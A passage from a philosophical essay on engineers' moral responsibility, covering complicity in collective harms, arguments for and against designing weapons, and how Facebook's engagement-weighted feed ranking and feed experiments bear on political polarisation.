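That is a modest result. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that people who disagree about what fairness means will agree on what is fair, and notes that their views may not overlap at all. Doorn herself warns that a consensus can reflect the interests of the most powerful members. But a team does not need to agree on much to decide who will add up the minutes. The procedure seems most useful when the gap exists only because each person assumed someone else was looking.

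Thompson prefers to change the organisation itself by giving certain people the specific task of monitoring how it works and making or recommending changes. If they neglect this task, it is clear whom to blame, even when many people caused the disaster. He admits that this addresses the problem of too many hands by adding more, though with better-defined duties. In the app company, a small group could measure the combined effect of all launches and have the power to block them. Thompson says that such overseers must be independent and well informed, and that these requirements conflict. People who know an organisation well usually have friends in it, while outsiders learn less.

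Thompson also warns against explaining a disaster by structural causes alone. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thinks the decision was politically understandable but made the report a worse guide for later decision-makers. A company that blames a failure on "the process" may be protecting someone in the same way.

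### Business models, users and voters

Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, objects to the focus on engineers on more political grounds. Companies, universities and charities have produced ethical principles, toolkits, courses and proposals for an oath like that of doctors, nearly all of which assume that technology will improve if its designers make better decisions. They cover how to build a product well, but rarely whether to build it or who should decide. Green thinks the worst harms come from elsewhere, particularly from business models that depend on collecting vast amounts of data and from companies with monopoly power. He adds that companies can use the language of ethics to fend off regulation, which critics call "ethics-washing", and that most notable improvements have come from activists, tech workers, journalists and scholars acting together.

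This is an argument about where to direct attention, and it does not show that engineers are innocent. As Davis argued, blame does not shrink when more people share it. But in practice, according to *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, people tend to blame one party less once they have found another to blame. Green's worry is therefore reasonable, since a scandal about a careless developer may well take the pressure off the company. Anger at the company may also make the developer's part seem smaller than it was.

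Companies can in turn point to their customers, since users write the angry comments that the feed promotes and drivers burn the petrol. The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps, whose work Placani builds on, thinks that unorganised people can be collectively responsible for harm that their actions predictably add up to. She requires that they knew or could have foreseen both the harm and that enough others were acting in the same way, and that they could have avoided the harm without a comparable sacrifice. On her account, a person belongs to the group responsible for climate change if she emits more than the amount that everyone could emit without making the problem worse.

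Cripps thinks the main duty of such people is to help organise a collective effort. Placani disagrees and says they should first cut their own emissions as far as they can. Both duties demand much more of people with cars and savings than of people without them. Hormio (2017) takes a middle position in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*. She limits direct individual responsibility to the luxury emissions of relatively wealthy people, because roads, houses and power stations determine much of what everyone else emits.

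The users of a feed are harder to blame. An adult who spends the evening provoking strangers is responsible for what he writes, but he does not know how many people the ranking will show it to. A fourteen-year-old who keeps seeing posts about dieting is the person harmed, and her tapping on them is hardly a reason to share the blame with her, because the ranking was built to make her likely to tap.

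Voters can change the rules for everyone, and on climate they may matter more than customers. *Climate Change and Professional Responsibility* reports a general consensus, to the extent that there is one, that the necessary cuts require regulation or a carbon tax. But the problem of many hands applies to voters too, since one vote almost never decides an election. Many voters also benefit from what they would have to vote against. The environmentalist Bill McKibben compared tackling climate change to "trying to build a movement against yourself". Children and people not yet born cannot vote.

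### Complicity

The arguments so far treat an engineer's contribution as one small cause among many. Philosophers who write about complicity reject this measure. They argue that an engineer who knowingly takes part in something harmful shares responsibility for it, even if it would have gone ahead in much the same way without her. They disagree about whether that responsibility comes from taking part or from contributing to the harm.

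Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), bases responsibility on participatory intention, meaning a person's intention to do her part in something a group does together. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that hardly any single crew made a difference to the firestorm, but every crew meant to do its part in the raid, so each is accountable for the harm the raid caused. On this view, a reservoir engineer cannot excuse herself by pointing out how little her field adds to global warming, because she meant to help the company produce oil and it did.

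In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that a person is complicit if she contributes to a wrong that somebody else commits, and knows or should know that she is doing so. Her help need not have been necessary, but it must have been the kind of help that could have been. She need not share the wrongdoer's purpose, though it is worse if she does. How much blame she deserves also depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely she acted and how central her help was. On Kutz's view, it takes some work to explain why an oil company's canteen cook is less complicit than its engineer, since the cook also does her part for the company. Lepora and Goodin can explain this by the engineer's plainly more central contribution.

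Hormio applies Kutz's approach to climate change. A participatory intention links people who belong to an organised body, such as the employees of a corporation or the citizens of a state, to what it does. She proposes a weaker "quasi-participatory" intention for people who merely happen to pollute alongside each other. She treats complicity as a kind of liability that does not always involve blame. Sometimes the fitting response is only agent-regret, the regret people feel about harm they helped to cause without being at fault. Agent-regret seems about right for the ten teams when they learn the total.

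She also thinks that people's duties as members of organisations matter more than their duties as private individuals, because companies and governments will not act unless enough of their members push them to or some other body forces them. Members in key positions have the strongest duties. This reverses the argument from many hands, because the reservoir engineer is one of billions of drivers but one of far fewer people whose opinion an oil company might listen to.

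The complicity argument is weakest in identifying the wrong that the engineer helps to commit. In law there can be no accomplice without a crime and a principal who commits it. Williams (2018) points out in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* that climate change has plenty of accomplices and no clear principals. Producing oil and selling petrol are legal, and most people think them respectable. If Lepora and Goodin's account needs a wrongdoer for the engineer to help, it hardly applies to a company doing lawful business. Kutz's account applies more readily, but it requires something that people do together. Hormio extends it to people who have no common plan, but it then covers nearly every driver in a rich country, so calling the engineer complicit no longer distinguishes her from her neighbours.

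The charge of complicity is much clearer if somebody in the organisation has done something definitely wrong. Hormio argues that corporations which spread misleading information to prevent climate regulation have taken on additional duties to cut emissions and compensate for harm. An employee who helped to write that information was complicit in the company's wrongdoing. It is less clear that the reservoir engineer was, since she worked on the oil and had no part in the deception, although the deception protected the market for her oil. Her conduct is harder to defend if she knew about the deception and carried on as before. Something similar would be true of the feed developer if executives had hidden research showing that the product hurt teenagers.

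Williams tries to defend the use of "complicity" in cases without a wrongdoer. An accomplice gives moral support to a crime, whether or not he affects it, and Williams thinks that people who live ordinary lives in rich countries give similar support to a destructive way of life. He does not consider them exactly guilty, because they have almost no way to opt out. He concedes that his view could become mere hand-wringing unless people are also willing to work for change. This is a serious problem for a charge that nearly everyone has to admit.

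Williams is more persuasive about institutions. In a decent organisation, doing one's job helps sustain an arrangement that serves a good purpose. When others in the organisation betray that purpose, the same work can become complicity, even though the person doing it has not changed how she works. She may then have to go outside her role. Williams thinks a whistleblower can do the best anyone could in her place and still have much to regret, because she has had to let down colleagues who trusted her.

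## Is designing weapons wrong, permitted or a duty?

The charge of complicity fits oil engineers badly because it is unclear what wrong they are helping anyone commit. The wrong is often clear with weapons. Soldiers have massacred civilians with the same models of rifle that other soldiers used to stop the massacres, and the rifles' designers had no say in either use.

Writers disagree about whether engineers should design weapons. John Forge thinks nobody should. Aaron Fichtelberg would allow it within the rules that philosophers have worked out for soldiers and governments. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks the world is better off with an arms industry that pursues only profit. Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, executives at the software company Palantir, say software engineers have a duty to help defend their country.

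### Designs that outlast their wars

In 1946 Mikhail Kalashnikov invented the AK-47, the assault rifle that armies and guerrillas have since carried all over the world. Sixty years later he told The Times that he did not worry when people used his guns for national liberation or defence, but that it distressed him to see the guns kill "peaceful people". He calmed himself by remembering that he had invented the rifle to protect his country. Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), thinks this should have given him little comfort.

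Forge's reason is that weapons research produces designs, which can outlast the weapons themselves. A particular rifle rusts away, but anyone with the skills and materials can keep building rifles to the same design for any purpose. Enthusiasts still build the onager, a one-armed catapult of the ancient world. A designer may therefore work for an excellent cause but have no way to limit the design to that cause.

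The physicist Leo Szilard is Forge's other example. From 1935 Szilard pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that German scientists would make one for the Nazis. By the time the American bombs were nearly ready, it was clear that Germany had no atomic bomb. In June 1945 Szilard and several colleagues wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited island. The government ignored them and dropped two bombs on Japanese cities. One of them used a technique called implosion, and today's much larger nuclear weapons still draw on its design.

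Forge starts from a principle that few people would dispute, that it is wrong to harm others without justification. Because weapons designers may say that they only do calculations in a laboratory and hurt no one, he adds the means principle, which holds that it is wrong knowingly to provide the means to harm unless the harm is justified. A weapons designer can hardly claim not to know what weapons are for, so she needs a justification. Forge accepts only one, which he gives in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), an exchange with the defence ethicist Jai Galliott. The designer must have good reason to believe that the new means of harm will prevent at least as much harm as it causes.

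Forge's argument against designing weapons does not depend on pacifism. He thinks Soviet factories were fully justified in building T-34 tanks to fight the Germans in the Second World War. But the Soviet army also used T-34s to crush the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956. The manager of a tank factory in 1943 had a good idea where that year's tanks were going, but a designer cannot know how every tank built to her design will be used. So on Forge's view, a person can fight in a just war or make shells for it without doing wrong, but an engineer who designs a new shell for that war does wrong. Pacifism would also be an awkward starting point for him, because if some weapons keep the peace by deterring attackers, a pacifist has a reason to want them.

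### Defence, deterrence and accuracy

One reply is that some weapons only protect people, but Forge has denied this since at least his 2004 article *The Morality of weapons research*. He thinks a mission can be defensive but a weapon cannot, because aggressors also have to defend what they have taken. In 1973, for example, Egypt and Syria used anti-aircraft missiles to cover their attack on Israel.

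Forge's main counterexample to the idea of a purely defensive weapon is missile defence, which looks like the best candidate for one. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a system, nicknamed Star Wars, to shoot down incoming Soviet missiles. The Soviet leadership saw it as part of a plan of attack, in which an American first strike would destroy most Soviet missiles on the ground and the shield would stop the few that survived. The two countries had already agreed in 1972 to restrict such systems, partly because an imperfect shield might tempt its owner to strike first. Henschke is more hopeful. In *Weapons for pacifism*, he suggests that because war does so much damage, people may have a moral duty to design weapons that serve pacifist ends, and one of his test cases is a system like Star Wars. Forge's point still applies, because whether such a shield makes war less likely depends on what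 other weapons its owner has.

A weapon can prevent harm through deterrence only while there is an enemy to deter. NATO kept cruise missiles in Europe to deter the Warsaw Pact, whose conventional armies were much larger. After the Cold War those armies were gone, and the United States fitted cruise missiles with different warheads and fired them in the Gulf Wars. An engineer who had worked on the missiles only to prevent a war in Europe would have seen them used to attack Iraq.

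Accurate weapons seem better placed to escape the argument because they let an attacker spare civilians, but they also help an attacker who wants to harm them. Forge imagines a bridge beside a hospital. An attacker who wants to hit the bridge and spare the hospital should use a guided bomb, but so should one who wants to hit the hospital. An accurate weapon can also hit a target chosen by mistake, as seems to have happened at Minab.

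Forge's position has become stricter. In 2004 he allowed exceptions where there was a strong assurance that people would use the results only as a just means in a just cause. In 2007 he advised young scientists never to do weapons research in peacetime. If an attacker threatened their country, they could do it, provided that they kept the patents, licensed the designs to the state only until the danger passed, and had the leftover weapons destroyed. He admitted that readers might call this utopian. By 2021 he wanted a ban on all weapons research. The stricter view is probably more consistent, because a design still exists after the emergency ends, and a state that has just won a war with a new weapon is unlikely to give up the licence.

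Forge is more lenient about how much designers are responsible for. Paul Mauser designed a carbine in 1898, and more than forty years later German killing squads used it to shoot at least a million people in the Soviet Union. Forge does not hold Mauser responsible for these murders. In his view, every weapons designer is responsible for providing a means to kill, but is responsible for particular killings only if she had reason to believe the weapon would be used in the conflict in which they occurred. By this test, someone who worked on the first Tomahawks in the 1970s bears little responsibility for the Minab strike. An engineer who updated the guidance a year or two before the strike, when war with Iran was a real possibility, would bear much more.

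### What is wrong with Forge's case

Galliott finds the view too demanding and too absolute, since modern weapons are the work of large groups whose members differ in how much they know and decide. He also worries that the argument would rule out designing cars, which kill people but whose design we regulate rather than forbid. Forge has a good answer to this: weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose, meaning what they are designed to do, is to kill. A lorry's primary purpose is to haul goods, and a terrorist who drives one into a crowd uses it for something else.

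A more serious problem is that Forge uses two different standards. He says that a design is justified if there is good reason to think it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes, but he rejects weapons research because no designer can have good reason to believe that her work will have *only* justified uses. A design could have some terrible uses and still prevent more harm than it causes. To reach his conclusion, Forge needs the stronger claim that designers cannot even estimate the balance. That claim is plausible for rifles but hard to believe for radar, which Robert Watson-Watt developed in Britain and which Forge counts as weapons research. Radar helped the Royal Air Force hold off the Luftwaffe in 1940, and air traffic controllers have relied on it ever since.

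If designers cannot estimate the balance, they cannot tell what will follow from refusing either. A country without new weapons might live in peace or might fall to a neighbour that has them. Forge avoids this difficulty by holding that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, so a designer is responsible for what people do with her weapon but not for what happens because she declined to make one. Much of his argument relies on this claim, which many people will reject. By this reasoning, even Davis's passer-by would be blameless if he left the child to drown. An engineer who could design something to stop the bombs falling on her city faces a more complicated choice than the passer-by, because her design may later kill other people's children. Still, it is strange to say that she has no reason to feel torn.

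Galliott takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks that the more power and skill someone has, the more she ought to do about a problem, and that engineers who leave the arms industry give up the chance to make weapons safer. He suggests that a guided weapon could abort a strike if it detected a Red Cross symbol or if the target was on a stored list of schools and hospitals. Such a list might have saved the children in Minab, but only if it had been more up to date than the target data.

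The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus reviewed Forge's 2019 book *The Morality of Weapons Research*, which shares its title with the earlier article. He reads Forge as holding that designing weapons is neither permissible nor excusable. Leveringhaus called the book's case "a formidable challenge for practical ethics" and said it remained to be seen how to deal with it. That seems fair. Forge has shown that good intentions and a just war do not settle the matter, because designs outlast both, but he has not shown that the later harm always outweighs the earlier good.

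### The rules of war for people in cubicles

Most people who think about the morality of war ask whether a war is just and whether the soldiers fight it justly, rather than condemning weapons in general. Just war theory, the body of principles for answering these questions, has roots in ancient pagan and Christian thought and has shaped much of the modern law of war.

Some principles of just war theory concern when a country may go to war (*jus ad bellum*). The country must have a just cause, which rules out aggression, and the right intention. A legitimate authority must declare the war, and only after every peaceful remedy has failed. Many versions add that the war must have a reasonable chance of success and that its expected good must be in proportion to its harm. Other principles concern conduct during the war (*jus in bello*). Soldiers may aim at enemy combatants but not at civilians,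 a rule known as discrimination, and they must not use force out of proportion to what it is meant to achieve. The rules of conduct bind soldiers on both sides, even those whose government had no right to start the war.

Forge argues from the principle of proportionality that a country makes its war unjust if it designs new weapons in order to win, a conclusion he admits is surprising. He reasons that the designs will outlast the war and add harms that nobody can estimate, so the country can no longer know that its war is proportionate. His argument would condemn the Allied side in the Second World War, since Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all developed weapons throughout it. Most readers will think that the principle is wrong or that Forge has misread it.

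Fichtelberg (2006), in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry*, accepts just war theory and asks what it requires of the people who make weapons. He noted that soldiers learn the ethics of war at their academies, while the codes of large arms companies dealt with honest business and shareholders' interests. Lockheed Martin's code did not address what customers did with its products, and the engineering societies' public-welfare clauses did not mention weapons.

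Fichtelberg argues that the ethics of war can apply to an engineer even though she is a civilian with a supervisor rather than a commanding officer, since a civilian who picks up a rifle must still not shoot other civilians. He also rejects the objection that her first duty is to her employer, because that loyalty gives way to more serious duties, as it does when someone blows the whistle. Courts have not accepted "I was following orders" as a soldier's excuse since the Nuremberg trials, and he sees no reason to accept "I was following the client's requirements" from an engineer.

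Fichtelberg thinks engineers and soldiers answer for different things. Engineers have what he calls second-order responsibility, which he compares to that of an accessory, who gives a criminal material support, or a conspirator, who takes part in a common plan. Somebody who sells guns to a street gang is responsible for some of the gang's violence, although he neither starts the fights nor picks the victims. Fichtelberg also cites the German industrialist Gustav Krupp, whom the Allies indicted at Nuremberg for helping to plan aggressive war although he held no military command. Krupp was too ill to stand trial, so his case shows what the prosecutors believed about civilian arms makers but not how the judges would have ruled.

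### Choosing an employer and a weapon

Fichtelberg thinks engineers have a weak responsibility for whether wars are just, because nobody consults them before a war begins, but they can still choose where to work. He starts from President Eisenhower's farewell warning about the "military-industrial complex", the alliance of a large permanent army with a large arms industry. Companies that profit from war may push a government towards it, and a big stockpile may make leaders feel invincible. He therefore thinks an engineer should ask whether her company's work makes war more likely and whether it sells to aggressive governments. Even defensive technology, he thinks, can give a government this false confidence, a view close to Forge's on missile shields. He says there can be no procedure for answering these questions.

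He is much firmer that nobody should work on weapons that are inherently cruel, indiscriminate or unchivalrous, because no one could use them without breaking the rules of conduct. He counts biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among these, and his example of an unchivalrous design is camouflage that disguises soldiers as children or old people. The prohibition also covers delivery systems and other equipment if the designer knows they are mainly for such weapons, just as a man who loads a gun for a murderer shares in the murder. He accepts research into protection against these weapons, although he admits that superiors may divert it to other uses.

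Other weapons are "morally mixed". Flamethrowers had a legitimate use against concrete bunkers in the Second World War, but most of their uses were horrible. Landmines go on killing civilians for decades after the fighting, and Fichtelberg reports that children under fifteen make up 30 to 40% of the victims. Yet mines in the fenced strip between North and South Korea endanger hardly any passers-by. The engineer has to ask whether people misuse the weapon often enough to make her responsible too.

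At the other end of the scale is what Fichtelberg calls "a perfectly normal weapon of war", whose designer he does not hold responsible if soldiers use it against civilians. He rejects strict liability for arms engineers because nearly everything they make is meant to do harm. A precise missile with a conventional warhead is a clear example of a normal modern weapon, so on his view responsibility for the deaths at the school in the Minab case falls fairly clearly on the officers who chose the target, not on the guidance designer. She would still have to ask herself whether she should work for a company that supplies the government that started this war.

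Fichtelberg's account matches common opinion better than Forge's, but it requires a good deal of foresight. In the 1970s the United States sold F-14 fighters to Iran, then an ally under the Shah. The Islamic Republic inherited the aircraft in 1979. An engineer who checked her employer's customers in 1975 would have found nothing alarming about Iran. This is the problem Forge raises, and Fichtelberg's duty to choose customers carefully reduces it without removing it, because a company that refuses to arm tyrants still cannot know who will govern a friendly country in ten years.

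One objection to Fichtelberg's ban on nuclear weapons is that it would have applied to Szilard in 1939, when it was reasonable to fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Fichtelberg quotes the International Court of Justice on the dangers of nuclear weapons and takes it to have found them intrinsically immoral. But the court said in 1996 that it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake, which is the situation that worried Szilard. Fichtelberg replies that engineers make weapons to be used and do not control whether they are. But a deterrent is meant to make its own use unnecessary, and he underestimates how hard it is to decide whether a designer may help build a threat that nobody should ever carry out.

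### MacIntosh's sniper

In *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, MacIntosh defends the arms industry with a story. A sniper has wounded a member of a platoon and shoots everyone who tries to rescue him. The platoon could retreat, but friendship, duty or a promise keeps each member there, and they are dying one by one. One of them is a psychopath who cares only about getting home and needs the others' help to get there. He shoots the wounded man, and the rest escape.

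MacIntosh thinks this may be the best outcome available. Most of the platoon survives, none of the others has to betray a friend, and the killer feels no guilt because he is incapable of it. Good results sometimes depend on people without good motives, which MacIntosh calls a division of moral labour. Most cultures need weapons at some time, but making devices for killing people at a profit is morally dubious. If some people are willing to do it, others can stay out of it until they need the weapons. MacIntosh attributes the psychopathic motive to the industry as a whole, not to arms workers, who he says include some of the most reflective and conscientious people he has met.

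The story may give others a reason to be glad if an engineer takes a job at a missile company, but it doesn't show that she would be right to take it. MacIntosh thinks the platoon should prosecute the psychopath, and he is unsure whether the killing was right or was a wrong redeemed by its good consequences. At most, he says, we should sometimes feel a "bizarre form of gratitude" that such people exist.

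MacIntosh also argues that arms makers should sell to whoever can pay. He imagines two small countries in an endless war, with no way to tell which is in the right. One gets a little money, buys the best weapons and wins, and even the losers are better off than if the war had gone on. A seller willing to arm only the just side would have sold to neither. But a seller who cares only about profit has a strong incentive to sell to both. Several governments supplied both Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, and that war lasted eight years and ended without a winner.

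MacIntosh treats a society's wealth as evidence of its moral merit. He argues that good societies respect rights, follow the rule of law and limit corruption, so people want to live and trade there, and on average these societies become richer. He infers that a society that can afford the most expensive weapons is probably a better one, and that selling to the highest bidder helps the better side to win. He thinks ability to pay is a more reliable guide than anybody's moral judgement, because prejudice and self-interest distort what people believe about their own wars.

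The premise is partly true, since rich countries today tend to be freer and less corrupt than poor ones. But arms sellers deal with particular governments, and a government's power to buy weapons depends on how much it can take from its people as well as on how rich they are. The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States but built a nuclear arsenal to match America's. The European empires of the nineteenth century were far richer than most of the peoples they conquered, so MacIntosh's rule implies that the gunmakers who armed them were helping the better side. Few people would now say that about Belgium's conquest of the Congo.

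MacIntosh considers a bad country that discovers valuable natural resources and spends the money on arms. He replies that it is seldom obvious who is bad, and that some countries are better than others partly because of luck. He also says that an evil regime will eventually lose its wealth, because others will not ally with it and richer societies will band together against it, as they did against Nazi Germany. He admits that he does not know how to define "eventually". Tens of millions of people died before Nazi Germany collapsed, and a seller who refused to arm it would have been easier to defend than one who armed it, trusting that it would lose.

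He offers two possible replies to a related objection. One is to grant that sellers should refuse evil buyers and limit his argument to wars in which neither side has the better claim. The other is to say that calling a society evil just means that its arrangements produce less wealth for everyone. This second reply makes the link between wealth and merit true by definition, so the link can no longer serve as evidence about any actual buyer. The first is much more reasonable and closer to common opinion. According to *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, most people would judge that arms makers should consider the risk of misuse in deciding what to produce and whom to sell it to.

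A suggestion in MacIntosh's chapter also bears on Forge's argument. MacIntosh thinks an engineer might be right to break her profession's code by secretly building a weapon that rusts out after five years, so that it becomes useless to anyone who captures it or to a friendly government that turns bad. A manufacturer might also be able to switch weapons off remotely. These measures would help with weapons that change hands, like the Iranian F-14s, but not much with copies, because anyone with the drawings can leave out the switch and use better steel.

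### The debt to the state

Developers of social media feeds are most often accused of harming people, but Karp and Zamiska, in *The Technological Republic* (2025), accuse them of wasting their talent. They complain that Silicon Valley raised enormous sums and hired many gifted engineers "merely to build photo-sharing apps" and chat interfaces. They argue that the software industry has an "affirmative obligation" to support the state that made its rise possible, and that its engineers have a duty to help defend the nation.

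Karp and Zamiska begin with Silicon Valley's history of military work. From the late 1950s Fairchild, whose semiconductor business helped create the Valley, made reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites. For a time Santa Clara County produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles, and companies such as Lockheed employed thousands of people there on weapons into the 1990s. A Pentagon research agency paid for the forerunners of the internet and for the satellite positioning system. Later founders turned to advertising, shopping and social media. Karp and Zamiska attribute this partly to a generation of programmers who had never lived through a war and did not want to upset their friends by working for the military.

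To get from this history to a duty to design weapons, the argument relies on two further premises. The first is that the industry could only have grown up in a society that protects individual rights against the state, and that the United States and its allies have a fragile military advantage over countries that do not protect those rights. The second is that artificial intelligence threatens this advantage, which makes the question urgent.

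Karp is a co-founder and the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software and artificial intelligence to American and allied defence and intelligence agencies, and Zamiska is its head of corporate affairs. If engineers accepted the duty, Palantir would find it easier to recruit and to justify its contracts. They are open about this and describe the book as the beginnings of a theory to go with the company's practice. This interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

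The readers quoted on the book's jacket accept its central complaint. The biographer Walter Isaacson agrees that the makers of "shiny consumer products" have held aloof from national purpose, and the retired general James Mattis calls the industry's focus "smug and complacent". Their criticism of the book is slight. Mattis says readers "may not agree with every observation", and the historian Niall Ferguson calls Karp a contrarian but means it kindly. Publishers choose such comments to sell books, so the lack of serious criticism in them is little evidence that the argument is strong.

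The weakest step in Karp and Zamiska's argument is the one from engineers owing the state something to their owing it weapons. Karp and Zamiska themselves regret that medical breakthroughs and education reform had to wait while engineers built food delivery apps. They also describe President Roosevelt's November 1944 letter to his chief science adviser, Vannevar Bush, about using the methods of wartime research for public health and national welfare once peace came. A developer who left a social media company to work on cancer screening would therefore seem to have fully met her obligation.

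It is also unclear who owes the debt. Fairchild and Lockheed did what the government paid them to do. A programmer born in 1998 has used the internet and pays taxes like everyone else, and she may have grown up in another country. Perhaps she owes more because the industry has made her rich, but governments usually collect that kind of debt through tax.

The argument from debt would also apply to engineers in every other country whose government built up its technology industry. Soviet engineers owed their training and laboratories to the Soviet state, so by this reasoning they had a duty to arm it. Karp and Zamiska would presumably answer that Western states deserve support because they protect individual rights. That is a better argument, but it doesn't rely on the debt. It makes the duty depend on whether a government's cause is good, so an engineer has to ask the questions that Fichtelberg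 would have her ask about her employer and its customers. Fichtelberg also pointed out that arms companies sell all over the world and put profit before patriotism, so working for a defence contractor is not always the same as defending one's country.

The two sides disagree most sharply about the Manhattan Project. Karp and Zamiska admire the period when Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues put scientists at the centre of the country's defence, and Ferguson praises their book as a manifesto for a similar new project. Forge sees the same scientists as people who lost control of the bomb within months of finishing it. Both accounts are right about the history. Szilard had a strong reason to start the work in 1939 but almost no power over it by the summer of 1945, and engineers who accept a duty to build weapons should expect to be in his position.

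Galliott's argument for a duty to build weapons avoids some of these difficulties because it relies on the harm that good design can prevent. He even suggests that a designer can be wrong to refuse, on her own authority, work that everyone else has approved. Such agreement is rare, and he grants that a war without public support is different, though he would blame the politicians for it rather than the designers. His case is strongest for people who build safeguards. He has in mind work like the alerts that officials reportedly ignored before the Minab strike.

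## Did social media engineers cause harm, and could they have known?

It is much less clear whether social media feeds harm people than whether missiles do. Critics mostly blame feeds for political hostility, the mass killing of Rohingya in Myanmar and mental illness among teenagers. The evidence differs for each harm, as does what the engineers knew, so an engineer might be blameless for one and bear considerable responsibility for another.

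### How a ranked feed chooses posts

When someone opens Facebook, the software collects the posts it could show, such as those from friends, groups and pages the person follows. For each post, a model estimates how likely the person is to like it, react with an emoji, comment on it or share it, based on what they and others have done before. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, a number staff chose to reflect how much the company values that action. It adds up the results to get a score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

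Wang and Zhuo, an engineering manager and a software engineer on Facebook's feed, explained in *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos* (2015) that the company also counted the time people spent on a post, because people often cared about posts without liking, commenting on or sharing them.

In January 2018 Facebook overhauled its feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to report how many points each type of interaction earned. A like was worth one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text five, and a significant comment 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

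Suppose the software ranks two posts for the same user. One shows a friend's photographs of a day at the seaside, and the other accuses the local council of lying about a new hostel for asylum seekers. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are Facebook's.

| Action | Weight | Chance, calm post | Points | Chance, angry post | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |
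| Reaction emoji | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.15 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 5% | 1.50 |
| Score | | | 0.75 | | 2.10 |

If a hundred similar people saw each post, the calm seaside post would get 26 responses and the angry one 21, so equal weights would rank the seaside post first. With Facebook's weights, the angry post scores nearly three times as much, mostly because five of the hundred would argue in the comments. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting angry posts at the top, because people comment when they are annoyed as well as when they are pleased, and the formula gives both kinds of comment 30 points.

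Other accounts of the leaked documents give almost the same weights. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that emoji reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, comments earned 15 to 30 points depending on their length, and a typical post scored a few hundred points, since the formula had many more terms than the table. The news station KEYT lists a reply to an event invitation at 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz list it at 30, but this discrepancy doesn't matter here.

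KEYT also reports that the weights came from experiments in which Facebook gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. Staff used the results to predict how much more the people who wrote them would post afterwards, so the weights reflected, at least in part, how well each kind of response kept people posting.

Facebook cut the weight of reaction emojis in 2020 to one and a half times that of a like, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. That would have changed little in the example, where the scores become 0.61 and 1.82, because they depend mostly on comments.

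### What experiments have found about politics

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the 2018 change would improve people's well-being by encouraging them to talk to friends instead of passively watching videos, and he expected them to spend less time on the site. According to internal memos, the company was also responding to a fall in likes, comments and reshares throughout 2017. After the change, people spent less time on the site, and the decline in comments slowed.

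That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was spreading best, which gave publishers a reason to make more of it. BuzzFeed had lost traffic through the change, so he had an interest in complaining. The accounts that political parties gave Facebook's researchers are more convincing, because they did not flatter the parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. A 2019 report, cited by Nieman Lab (2021), also found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion and guns.

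This is good evidence that the ranking rewarded hostile posts and that politicians responded by writing more of them. It doesn't show whether readers became more hostile, which researchers have tried to find out by changing people's feeds.

The largest project took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, then called Facebook. The company could not censor the findings, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months they were neither less polarised nor better informed than users who had kept the ranked feed.

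Facebook's chronological feed contained 43% less uncivil content, but also 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. The team also tried removing reshared posts, which more than halved the political news in people's feeds and left them knowing less about the news, but did not affect polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues showed 23,377 users about a third less content from sources that shared their politics, and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

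More recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have found effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank feeds without the company's help. A language model picked out posts that showed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. In a ten-day study in the summer of 2024, the extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. Of the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a comparison group, on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

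*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* appeared in *Science* in 2025. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of the usual rise in American partisan hostility, and the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that a shift of this size is meaningful. The data are consistent with a gain in warmth anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones, which complicates the usual story that hostility drives engagement.

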